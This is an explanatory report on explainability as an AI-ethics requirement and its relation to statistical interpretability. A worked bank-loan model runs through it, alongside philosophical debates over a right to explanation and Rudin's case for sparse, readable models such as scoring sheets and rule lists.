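# Explainability as a requirement in AI ethics, and what it has to do with interpretability in statistics

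## What explainability and interpretability mean

In AI ethics, explainability is the requirement that an organisation using a statistical or machine learning model to make a decision about a person can explain that decision to the person, a regulator or a court. Many ethical codes and several laws contain this requirement in some form. In statistics and machine learning, interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand a model. The two words overlap so much that many writers use them interchangeably. Unlike the technical property, though, the ethical requirement is meant to make those who use models answerable for what they do with them. People disagree about whether explaining a model's behaviour can achieve that, partly because they use the same words for different things.

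Concern about explainability is older than present-day AI. Expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules written by human specialists, grew too complicated for users to follow, so researchers began working on explanations. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) date the revival of the subject to 2016 and give three causes: researchers needed tools to explain the results of many-layered neural networks, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial firms wanted explanations for safety-critical systems.

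### A loan model, worked through

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a fitted function. It turns facts about a case into a prediction or some other output, and "fitted" means that an algorithm chose its numbers to match past cases. Each fact that goes in is a feature. Suppose a bank fits a model to its records of past borrowers with two features, annual income in thousands of euros and debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments, in per cent), and obtains this:

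log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt ratio

The odds of repayment are the probability that the borrower repays divided by the probability that the borrower does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Using this scale lets the model add up contributions from each feature without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. A score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

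For example, an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has a debt ratio of 25 per cent gets a score of 0.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = −0.5, which means odds of about 0.61 and a probability of repayment of about 0.38. The bank needs a threshold to turn this prediction into a decision. This bank lends when the probability is 0.5 or more, so it refuses the applicant.

Each coefficient can be explained in plain words. If two applicants have the same debt ratio and one earns 1,000 euros more, that applicant's log-odds are 0.05 higher, which makes the odds about 5 per cent higher. A difference of 10,000 euros raises the log-odds by 0.5 and the odds by about 65 per cent, since e^0.5 is about 1.65. With an income of 40,000 euros, the applicant above would have had odds of exactly 1, which is a probability of 0.5, and would have got the loan. Each extra point of debt ratio lowers the odds by a little under 10 per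 cent, so it offsets 2,000 euros of income.

An extra 10,000 euros of income multiplies every applicant's odds of repaying by the same factor, but the change in probability varies. For an applicant who earns 80,000 euros and has the same debt ratio, the probability rises only from 0.88 to 0.92. The coefficient describes a difference between applicants with different incomes, and it does not show that a pay rise would make any of them more likely to repay, because the association may not be causal.

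Real credit scoring has used the same method, logistic regression. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, described the method in a 2011 technical document and gave interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with several hundred decision trees. A single tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the debt ratio above 22?") with a prediction at the end of each path, and a small one is as easy to follow as the formula. But a model that adds up hundreds of trees has no coefficient for income. Questions about income appear throughout the model, and the effect of another 10,000 euros depends on everything else about the applicant. The bank can still find the effect for one applicant by changing the income figure and running the model again, but nobody can work it out by reading the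 model.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular neural network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image. The loan formula has three parameters and needs four operations to produce a score. Publishing every parameter and operation would completely explain any network, as Gilpin and colleagues point out, but hardly anyone could use that explanation.

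### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it works. The cause may be the model's owner, the person trying to understand it or the model itself, a distinction the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in 2016. Burrell also argued that different forms of opacity call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) builds on that argument.

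The loan model can illustrate all three. If the bank treats its coefficients as a trade secret, the model is opaque to the applicant however simple it is, and the remedy is disclosure. If the bank publishes the formula but the applicant doesn't know what a logarithm is, the model is opaque to the applicant but clear to a statistician, and the remedy is teaching or translation. If the bank switches to a neural network, the model is too complex for even the bank's own statisticians to understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people who can understand each part of a system may still be unable to examine the whole, because it has too many connections and weights.

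*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanation methods can address opacity that comes from lack of training or from the mismatch between algorithms and human reasoning. It argues that deliberate secrecy is hard to solve, and that in some cases nobody may want to solve it. An outsider who receives an explanation of a secret model has to trust the owner that the explanation is good.

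*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. People may fail to understand the fitted function, and they may separately fail to understand the training process that produced it. Neither is opaque for a linear model. Lipton notes that mathematicians can prove that a linear model's training will settle on a single solution. No comparable guarantee covered the training of deep networks when Lipton wrote.

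### Two words without settled meanings

Lipton objected that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he divided the idea into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and it has three levels. A person may be able to work through the entire calculation in reasonable time; each part, such as a coefficient, may have an intuitive meaning; or the training algorithm may be well understood. Post-hoc explanation concerns whatever else people can learn about a model once it has been trained, from pictures, similar past cases, or a simpler model fitted to imitate it.

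The loan formula is transparent at every level, but Lipton denied that linear models are inherently interpretable. If the bank's formula had 5,000 features, nobody could work through it, and if those features were elaborate combinations of other data, the coefficients would be hard to interpret. A compact neural network could then be more transparent than the formula. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and sorts models by Lipton's three levels. It has to limit the depth of its decision trees to keep them simple enough for a person to work through.

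In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on work by Biran and Cotton to define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explainability as the same thing. This definition focuses on the person rather than the model, so a very complex model could count as fairly interpretable if it came with a good enough explanation.

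*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of black boxes. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose builders constrained its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know of the subject, for instance by allowing only a few features. An "explanation", in the usual technical sense, is a separate model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour, and Rudin considers the term misleading.

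Other researchers define the two terms differently. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, while interpretable models need not be explainable. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, stays close to Rudin, defining interpretability as what a given person can understand from the fitted function alone and explainability as covering the methods that present what the function does not show. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, tabulate conflicting definitions and add their own, in which interpretability means seeing how inputs relate to outputs and explainability means seeing the inner workings, nearly the reverse of Leblanc's usage. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the words as synonyms and observe that data scientists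 prefer "interpretability" while most policy documents use "explainability".

Because of this confusion, a rule that AI decisions must be "explainable" could mean either that the bank must use a formula like the one above or that it may keep its neural network and attach a report from a second model.

In this report, an *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a trained person to follow from input to output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces after the model is built. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches what the model does. The *explainability requirement* is the ethical or legal demand for explainability, which leaves open how to meet it.

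### Explaining a prediction, a model and a decision

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For the loan model, the coefficients are the global explanation. The sum 0.5 + 1.5 − 2.5 is the local one, and it shows that the applicant's debts counted for more than their income. Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as another name for local explainability, but the two are different. The bank can explain this single refusal without a second method, and some post-hoc methods are global, such as those that approximate an entire neural network with one decision tree.

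If a model is interpretable, the local explanation of a single output follows from the global explanation of how the model works. People often have only a local explanation of an opaque model, and it may not apply to the next case. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output. The map may look very different after a move of a single pixel.

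Neither kind of explanation fully answers the applicant who asks why the bank refused. The model produced a score of 0.38, and a bank with a threshold of 0.35 would have lent on that score. The refusal therefore depended as much on the threshold as on the score, and the threshold is not part of the model. The model also doesn't include the bank's reasons for using these two features, its checks on the income figure, or its policy on when staff may overrule the result.

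Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about how a model functions from questions about how people designed, tested and govern it. He reserves "transparency" for the governance questions, whereas Lipton used it for the model's mechanics. Mittelstadt also reports a list from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute of six things an explanation of an AI system may address: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effect on society. An account of the model's arithmetic mainly addresses the rationale.

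Miller, following Biran and Cotton, describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was reached. The bank might justify its threshold by showing what it lost on past loans that scored below 0.5. If the income figure belonged to somebody else, the bank might explain the score perfectly and still have no justification for the refusal.

### What accountability requires

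*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is a particular person or body, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, so a statement to the general public does not count as accountability.

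Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Bovens argues that it is, because without it an actor is merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal or punitive. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress, and a forum also imposes a consequence when it blocks or amends a decision.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition also fits the bank. The bank is the actor, as deployer (the organisation that uses the model to make decisions). The model cannot be the actor because it has no duties and cannot be penalised.

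| Element in Bovens's account | In the loan case | Can an explanation of the model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The bank; an ombudsman, regulator or court | No |
| Obligation | A law or code that compels the bank to answer | No |
| Explanation | How the score came about and how the bank used it | Yes, for the score |
| Justification | Why these features and this threshold are acceptable | No |
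| Questions | The forum asks for records, tests or reasons | No |
| Judgement | The forum finds the refusal proper or improper | No |
| Consequences | A reversed decision, compensation, a fine | No |

An explanation of a model can therefore supply part of one step. That part may still matter a great deal, because a forum that knows how the score was produced can ask sharper questions and has better grounds for its judgment. Beaudouin and colleagues call explainability an input to accountability, alongside records that let an investigator trace a decision and audits that use them. Bovens makes a similar point about open government, which may give forums the information they need but does not ensure that any forum examines it. If the bank explains the score perfectly to the refused applicant, but the applicant has nobody to take the explanation to, the bank has still not been held to account.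 An ombudsman with the power to reverse refusals could learn a good deal from the bank's records of whom it refused and who repaid, without following any of the model's calculations.

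## The case that people are owed explanations

Many people who write about AI ethics single out explanations as something deployers owe, though explaining a model is only a small part of holding a bank to account. Some of the calls for explanations came from industry and campaigners. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who asked for "intelligible machines" in 2016. It also cites the Asilomar principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in 2017 and which include the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

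The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the demand its best-known form. Floridi and colleagues (2018), and then Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019), compared published sets of AI principles and found that much of their content matched four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medical ethics in 1979: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and harms justly. They thought AI needed one more, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). Explicability makes the other principles usable, because nobody can tell whether a lending model treats applicants justly, or whom to blame if it does not, without knowing something about both. The drawback of using one word for both questions is that a bank can explain how its model works without saying who is responsible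 for it.

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted explicability in its non-binding ethics guidelines. According to a summary by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics of data use, the group's transparency requirement has three parts. Traceability means documenting the data and algorithms well enough for someone to find out later why a decision was wrong. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their expertise. The group also wanted organisations to explain how far the system shapes their decisions and why they use it. The refused loan applicant could therefore ask why the bank lends by formula, which an explanation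 of the score would not cover.

A guideline can list what organisations should explain without showing that anyone is owed an explanation. Philosophers have tried to show that people are owed explanations, but they disagree about who is owed them.

### Self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses this case alongside Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh argues that a bureaucracy can be opaque in much the same way as an algorithm, and that the right to explanation applies to both.

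The argument uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, on which a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To establish a right, Vredenburgh has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules they live under, plan around them, and get mistakes and unfairness put right. Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others and no one person knows all the rules and facts, so a decision-maker can act for bad reasons without those below finding out. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, or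 if it distributes goods they cannot reasonably do without. Punishment is the clearest case, since it is legitimate only if people had the chance to learn the rules and keep to them. Credit can also qualify in a society where people need to borrow to carry out their plans.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations because evidence of wrongdoing may not be enough. Behm applied for a number of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer required a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal regulator. Evidence was enough for Behm, but an applicant without a lawyer in the family could have had the same evidence and not recognised what it showed.

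Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it in a particular case. People need it to comment on a rule or challenge a decision. A causal explanation states the rule and what generally causes the outcome the institution wants, so that people know what they could change about themselves.

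For the refused loan applicant, the normative explanation would be the bank's scoring rule and threshold, and its reasons for them. The causal explanation would cover whether paying off debts makes people in this position more likely to repay a new loan. The model's coefficients need not be causal, so they are not enough to establish this. Even a bank with a fully interpretable model would therefore need to do further research, which Vredenburgh acknowledges is social science. Causal explanations also discourage gaming, because applicants who act on them actually become better borrowers.

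The hardest condition for this argument to meet is that explanations not cost too much, since they must be both true and intelligible. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useful only to experts, a simple one may leave out what mattered, and a bank could not afford to tailor one to every applicant. Vredenburgh responds that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules, plus free access to experts who help people use it, as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

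Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, known as Robodebt, shows how useful a general description of how a system works can be. The system spread each claimant's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have income in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and many received mistaken debt notices. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

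Robodebt's rule, however, was one line of arithmetic. With a neural network, the high-level rule would have to come from a post-hoc explanation. Vredenburgh says such explanations can be produced at little cost, but this is the weakest part of the argument, because a low-fidelity explanation would give the applicant a false rule to plan around. Vredenburgh recognises this danger and argues that where stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation can rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh notes that American law treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender might have to give up its network.

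### Publicity

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who exercise power owe explanations primarily to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan applicant would still owe an explanation even if the applicant found another lender and no longer cared about the reason.

The argument begins with power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise more of it. When courts in many parts of the United States use one company's risk score, the head of that company can now influence bail decisions in all of them, which previously took legislation or a court ruling. Good ends alone do not make using power permissible unless they are overwhelmingly important. The powerful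 must also follow proper procedures (what Lazar calls legitimacy) and have the right to exercise power (authority). Lazar thinks authority comes from authorisation by the people subject to it.

Lazar then argues that neither authority nor legitimacy is possible in secret. If a town lets a computer pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice, you cannot tell whether a stranger who orders you to pick up litter is a constable. The town has therefore failed to give the constables any authority over you. Legitimacy also needs publicity, since people cannot hold officials to standards if they cannot tell whether the officials are meeting them. Lazar adds a bolder claim, that people who cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals are not their equals. Lazar answers the objection that secrecy merely hides how officials treat people by arguing that social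 relations consist partly in how those involved understand them. But the argument does not need the bolder claim, because the point about holding officials to standards is enough to support a requirement of publicity.

Lazar asks for the ability to explain when called on, at a level a reasonably competent citizen can follow. The explanation can concern a whole system instead of each decision. It should cover the rules, the data, whether similar cases were treated alike, and who authorised whom. It should also cover robustness, meaning whether a small change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between two equally accurate models, would have reversed many decisions. Lazar uses Robodebt too, but as a case where explanation exposed a rule the government had no right to apply.

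A regulator acting for the public could ask the bank whether applicants with the same finances but different ethnic origins get the same score, and how many refusals would become loans if the bank refitted its model on slightly different records. The refused applicant would have a claim to the answers mainly as a citizen. That claim is weaker against a bank than against a benefits office. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from companies that only operate with the public's permission. An ordinary lender seems to be the second kind. It would have to show that it is authorised to do what it does, but it might not have to meet the full procedural standards.

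Some critics say that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and that patients have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Banks and applicants do not share interests in that way, and a bank cannot check its predictions about the people it refused. Other critics worry that people will game any system whose rules they know. Lazar, unlike Vredenburgh, can reply that the public's representatives can receive the explanation in confidence, as they do for military decisions.

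### Reasons from the people behind the machine

Vredenburgh's argument would apply equally to a bank whose clerks made all its decisions. The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen make this point central to their own argument. They reject the "asymmetry thesis", the view that people have a special claim to an explanation because a machine made the decision. They argue that no decision is purely a machine's, since people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to give the task to a machine. They also argue that a machine's involvement isn't troubling in itself, since people let software choose songs or routes without being troubled by it. And if an overworked doctor phones to say that you need heart surgery but gives no reasons, you have as much cause for complaint as if the diagnosis had come from software.

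Jongepier and Keymolen base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and plans for one's own reasons. This ability requires relevant knowledge. People lack many kinds of knowledge without anyone wronging them, so they set two conditions: the knowledge must matter to something central in the person's life, and somebody else must have it or be responsible for providing it. When both hold, withholding an explanation resembles lying, because the person cannot choose what they are really doing.

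The explanation has to consist of reasons. "Why?" can ask for causes ("how come?") or for reasons ("what for?"). A man who orders a vegetarian dish may say that his parents were vegetarians, which is a cause, or that eating less meat reduces emissions, which is a reason. A breakdown of the applicant's score into income and debts gives causes. Jongepier and Keymolen want someone at the bank to say why it regards those debts as grounds for refusal, in terms that help the applicant decide whether to pay some off, try another lender or contest the decision. They always direct the demand for an explanation at people rather than algorithms, as the US Congress did when it summoned Facebook's founder to answer questions about the company.

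This view does not require showing that machines are special, but its boundaries are unclear. A mortgage surely affects something central in a person's life, while credit for a new phone probably does not, and many loans fall in between. Jongepier and Keymolen also write that people have a right to know why a friend is late, which is hard to reconcile with their condition that the knowledge be substantial.

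Despite their differences, these philosophers all ask for the reasons for the rule as well as an account of how an output arose. Giving those reasons is closer to justification.

### Principle, requirement or duty

Some bioethicists doubt that explicability deserves a place beside the four older principles. Ursin and colleagues argue that those principles already cover it, because doctors have to explain themselves to obtain informed consent and justice requires that patients be able to appeal. Cortese and colleagues (2022) object to calling explicability a principle, arguing that a moral principle is a general norm concerning final ends, whereas explicability always serves some other principle. They call it an epistemic requirement, meaning something people need to know to fulfil the moral principles.

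Jonathan Adams, who defends the fifth principle for medicine, thinks this standard is too demanding. Beauchamp and Childress originally presented their principles as "mid-level" ones, which connect moral theories to practical decisions and which people with rival theories can accept. Adams argues that explicability qualifies because, under any plausible theory, it would be reckless for professionals to use tools they knew they could not understand. A principle about other principles also has a precedent. In 2005 the bioethicist Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle", which requires people to prevent conflicts among the other four.

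Adams makes a reasonable case for the title, but little depends on it, because both sides value explicability for what it makes possible and so have reason to care whether explanations actually make it possible. Cheon addresses the more practical question of how much weight explicability should have against other values, and proposes a prima facie duty, one that binds unless a stronger moral reason outweighs it. Everyone who designs, commissions or regulates a model for morally significant decisions shares the duty, and those who want to leave the model opaque have to justify doing so. Greater accuracy might justify it in medical diagnosis, for example, or speed in an emergency. Cheon adds that the legitimacy of any such trade-off depends on the consent of the people it affects, which is a demanding condition. A bank that wanted to replace its formula with several hundred decision trees could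 not rely on better predictions alone, and it isn't obvious how it would get its borrowers' consent.

Cheon holds that the loan officer needs an explanation to decide whether to accept the score, and the applicant needs one to have good grounds for trusting the bank. Trust here means more than reliance, because a trustworthy party is competent and also treats other people's reliance on it as a reason to act well. Cheon admits that people can sometimes have such grounds without an explanation. For example, nobody needs to know how a pill works if trials have shown it to be safe and effective and doctors know when to prescribe it. Lending is different, in Cheon's view, because applicants expect a fair process as well as a correct result, and they can't check whether the process is fair without seeing it.

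The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that explanations are useless to applicants, who cannot judge whether a high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse them. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary even when it is not enough. Vredenburgh's idea of free experts is a better reply, since the experts would supply the knowledge the applicant lacks.

### Is there a right at all?

A prima facie duty leaves room for exceptions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They examine a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason. Public reason is the idea that those who hold political power must justify its use in terms that citizens can accept. They argue that a right to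 an explanation is either superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

The loan case shows why explanations might seem unnecessary. An applicant whose income the bank has recorded wrongly needs to see the figure, not how the model weighs it. If the bank discriminates, its records will show this better than an explanation of any one refusal.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks automation creates a special right, but it does not apply to Vredenburgh or to Jongepier and Keymolen, who do not hold that view.

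They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision. Their most interesting argument is that such cases are too few and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But nobody can pick out these cases beforehand. Until the bank gives its reasons, an applicant with an unjustified refusal looks like every other refused applicant. Rarity also doesn't rule out a right, since people have rights of appeal even though most verdicts are sound.

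*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) gives a further reason to think that other safeguards are not enough. If a deployer publishes its system's goals, error rates and biases, people can object to the system as a whole. But a system that is acceptable overall can still misjudge one person, who may dispute its reasoning while accepting every fact. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio is 25 per cent only because of a car loan that ends next month. The figure is correct, and knowing the model's error rate would not help the applicant challenge the decision. The applicant has to know that the decision rested on the debt ratio before pointing out that the ratio is about to fall.

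This does not show that every refusal needs an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that in hiring, employers may owe one only when there is evidence of unfairness, such as a suspicious pattern of rejections. On that point, Vredenburgh disagrees with Karlan and Kugelberg less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, question whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check it. They argue that both demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover their criteria rather than set them in advance. A university choosing a researcher may be in this position. If it adopted a rule that outsiders can check, such as counting publications, it might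 well choose worse people. Cordasco and Véliz find the same trade-off in human decisions and in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot ground a general right by itself, because requiring "thick" explanations would systematically make decisions worse. Where people do have a claim to such an explanation, the claim rests on legality, fairness or trust.

This may matter little to the loan applicant, because lending does not seem very open-ended. The bank decides in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, and it can see who does. The objection has more force in hiring and promotion. Vredenburgh could answer that a high-level description of the rules is not a thick explanation, and that a complex process can still make the decisions. But a description that is only roughly true of the process is less reliable, and reliability is one of the two things Cordasco and Véliz say self-advocacy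 needs. The objection is less of a problem for Lazar and Cheon, because their arguments already rest on legitimacy and trust.

Buijsman questions the assumption that a more accurate model leads to more accurate decisions. Staff may ignore a good model or follow a bad one, and they struggle to tell which they have if they aren't given reasons. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system did produce better results in practice, people could not object to it because of its results, though they could still object out of concern for people's autonomy. On this view, the decision has to be explainable, but the AI system does not. Deployers should avoid using opaque AI where its output comes close to being the decision and staff merely check it, but they may use it in other roles. The bank's score would be unacceptable because the threshold turns it directly into a decision. An opaque model that spotted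 missing payslips would be acceptable, since a loan officer would still make the decision and could explain the grounds for it.

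## The case for using only models people can read

Buijsman would accept an opaque model as long as somebody can still explain the decision, but Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. If a post-hoc explanation matched the bank's opaque model for every possible applicant, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation to make its lending decisions. An explanation that matches the model for only, say, 90 per cent of applicants is false for the other 10 per cent, and no applicant can tell which group they are in.

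An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features correlate with race in American data, so a second model that used race could imitate the predictions fairly well, but it would wrongly explain that defendants were high-risk because they were black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its own model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too.

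The argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. It is weaker against other kinds. Rerunning an opaque model with a higher income, for example, correctly shows an applicant how the result would change, even though the bank could not use that answer in place of the model. Rudin replies that people also need to combine a score with facts the model left out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to adjust for that themselves, and some may not know it. With a readable formula, they could see that the seriousness of the charge was missing. Simpler models also leave less room for clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of files will contain a mistake.

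### Scoring sheets, rule lists and additive models

A scoring sheet gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. The one below, which Rudin reproduces, predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points, though the sheet looks like something a parole board might have drawn up.

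| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking local ordinances | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a risk of 26.9 per cent. This is the same kind of formula as the loan model. The log-odds are the score minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

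A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin's example, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, has three rules. The first predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, the second for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third for anyone with more than three prior offences. If none of them applies, the list predicts no arrest.

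A generalised additive model is more flexible. It replaces each coefficient with a curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Suppose the bank fits one to its loan records:

log-odds of repayment = 0.1 + f(income) + g(debt ratio)

The refused applicant, with an income of 30,000 euros and a debt ratio of 25 per cent, might get 0 from the income curve and −0.6 from the debt curve. The total is −0.5, as before. If the income curve gives 0.5 at 40,000 euros, earning 10,000 more would again have secured the loan. But the curve can flatten out above 60,000, so the same raise adds nothing for someone on 80,000, whereas the original formula had to add 0.5 for everybody. Rudin (2025) gives age as an example in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent.

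### Making the algorithm keep it simple

An ordinary fitting algorithm looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on past cases. To get a sparse model, meaning one with few terms, its designers add a charge for size. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of error the designer will accept in exchange for one rule fewer. Take λ = 0.01 and 1,000 past cases. A fourth rule that corrected eight mistakes would lower the first part by 0.008 and raise the second by 0.01, so the algorithm would leave it out. A rule that corrected 15 would go in. RiskSLIM makes a similar trade. It measures error with the logistic loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, charges for each fact that earns points, and allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10.

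Finding the best such model is hard because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. Older methods, such as the CART algorithm of 1984, build a decision tree one question at a time, choosing whichever question helps most at that point. Rudin says such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS instead uses theorems to rule out whole families of lists without testing them, and it found the best list for its Florida data in under a minute. Even so, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that methods which aim for sparsity take significantly longer to train, and calls this an "interpretability tax".

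Additivity restricts the model's form. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes two ways of learning the curves. Explainable boosting machines use boosting, which adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Neural additive models use a separate small neural network for each feature. Each tree or network uses only one feature, so all the components for income add up to a single curve that the bank can plot. The drawback is that the effect of income cannot depend on the debt ratio. Designers can relax this restriction by allowing selected pairs of features, but this gives people more to read.

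### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin thinks a model restricted to three rules is often no less accurate than one with no restrictions, because many quite different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four views of one murder. The Rashomon set consists of the models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's.

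*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 features of credit history that FICO released for a competition in 2018. The task is to predict who will default. Boosted trees were right 72.3 per cent of the time on test data, an eight-layer neural network 72.2 per cent, logistic regression 73.1 per cent and a two-layer additive model 73.8 per cent, each give or take about two points. Yet the models relied on different information. Scrambling one feature, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, increased the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent and the logistic regression's by only 2 per cent. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual applicants, who may then have grounds for complaint.

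If there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. All possible models can be treated as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within some short distance, and the Rashomon set (the set of good models) has room for four separate balls of that radius, then it contains at least four simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved a result of this kind, under stated assumptions, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin and colleagues found two good, simple models for the FICO data. A decision tree with seven end points was right about 72 per cent of the time, and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.3 per cent.

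Noise in the data explains why this should be common. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one of them later falls ill. A complicated model fitted to past loans will partly learn such accidents and do worse on new applicants. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues set out these steps in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023).

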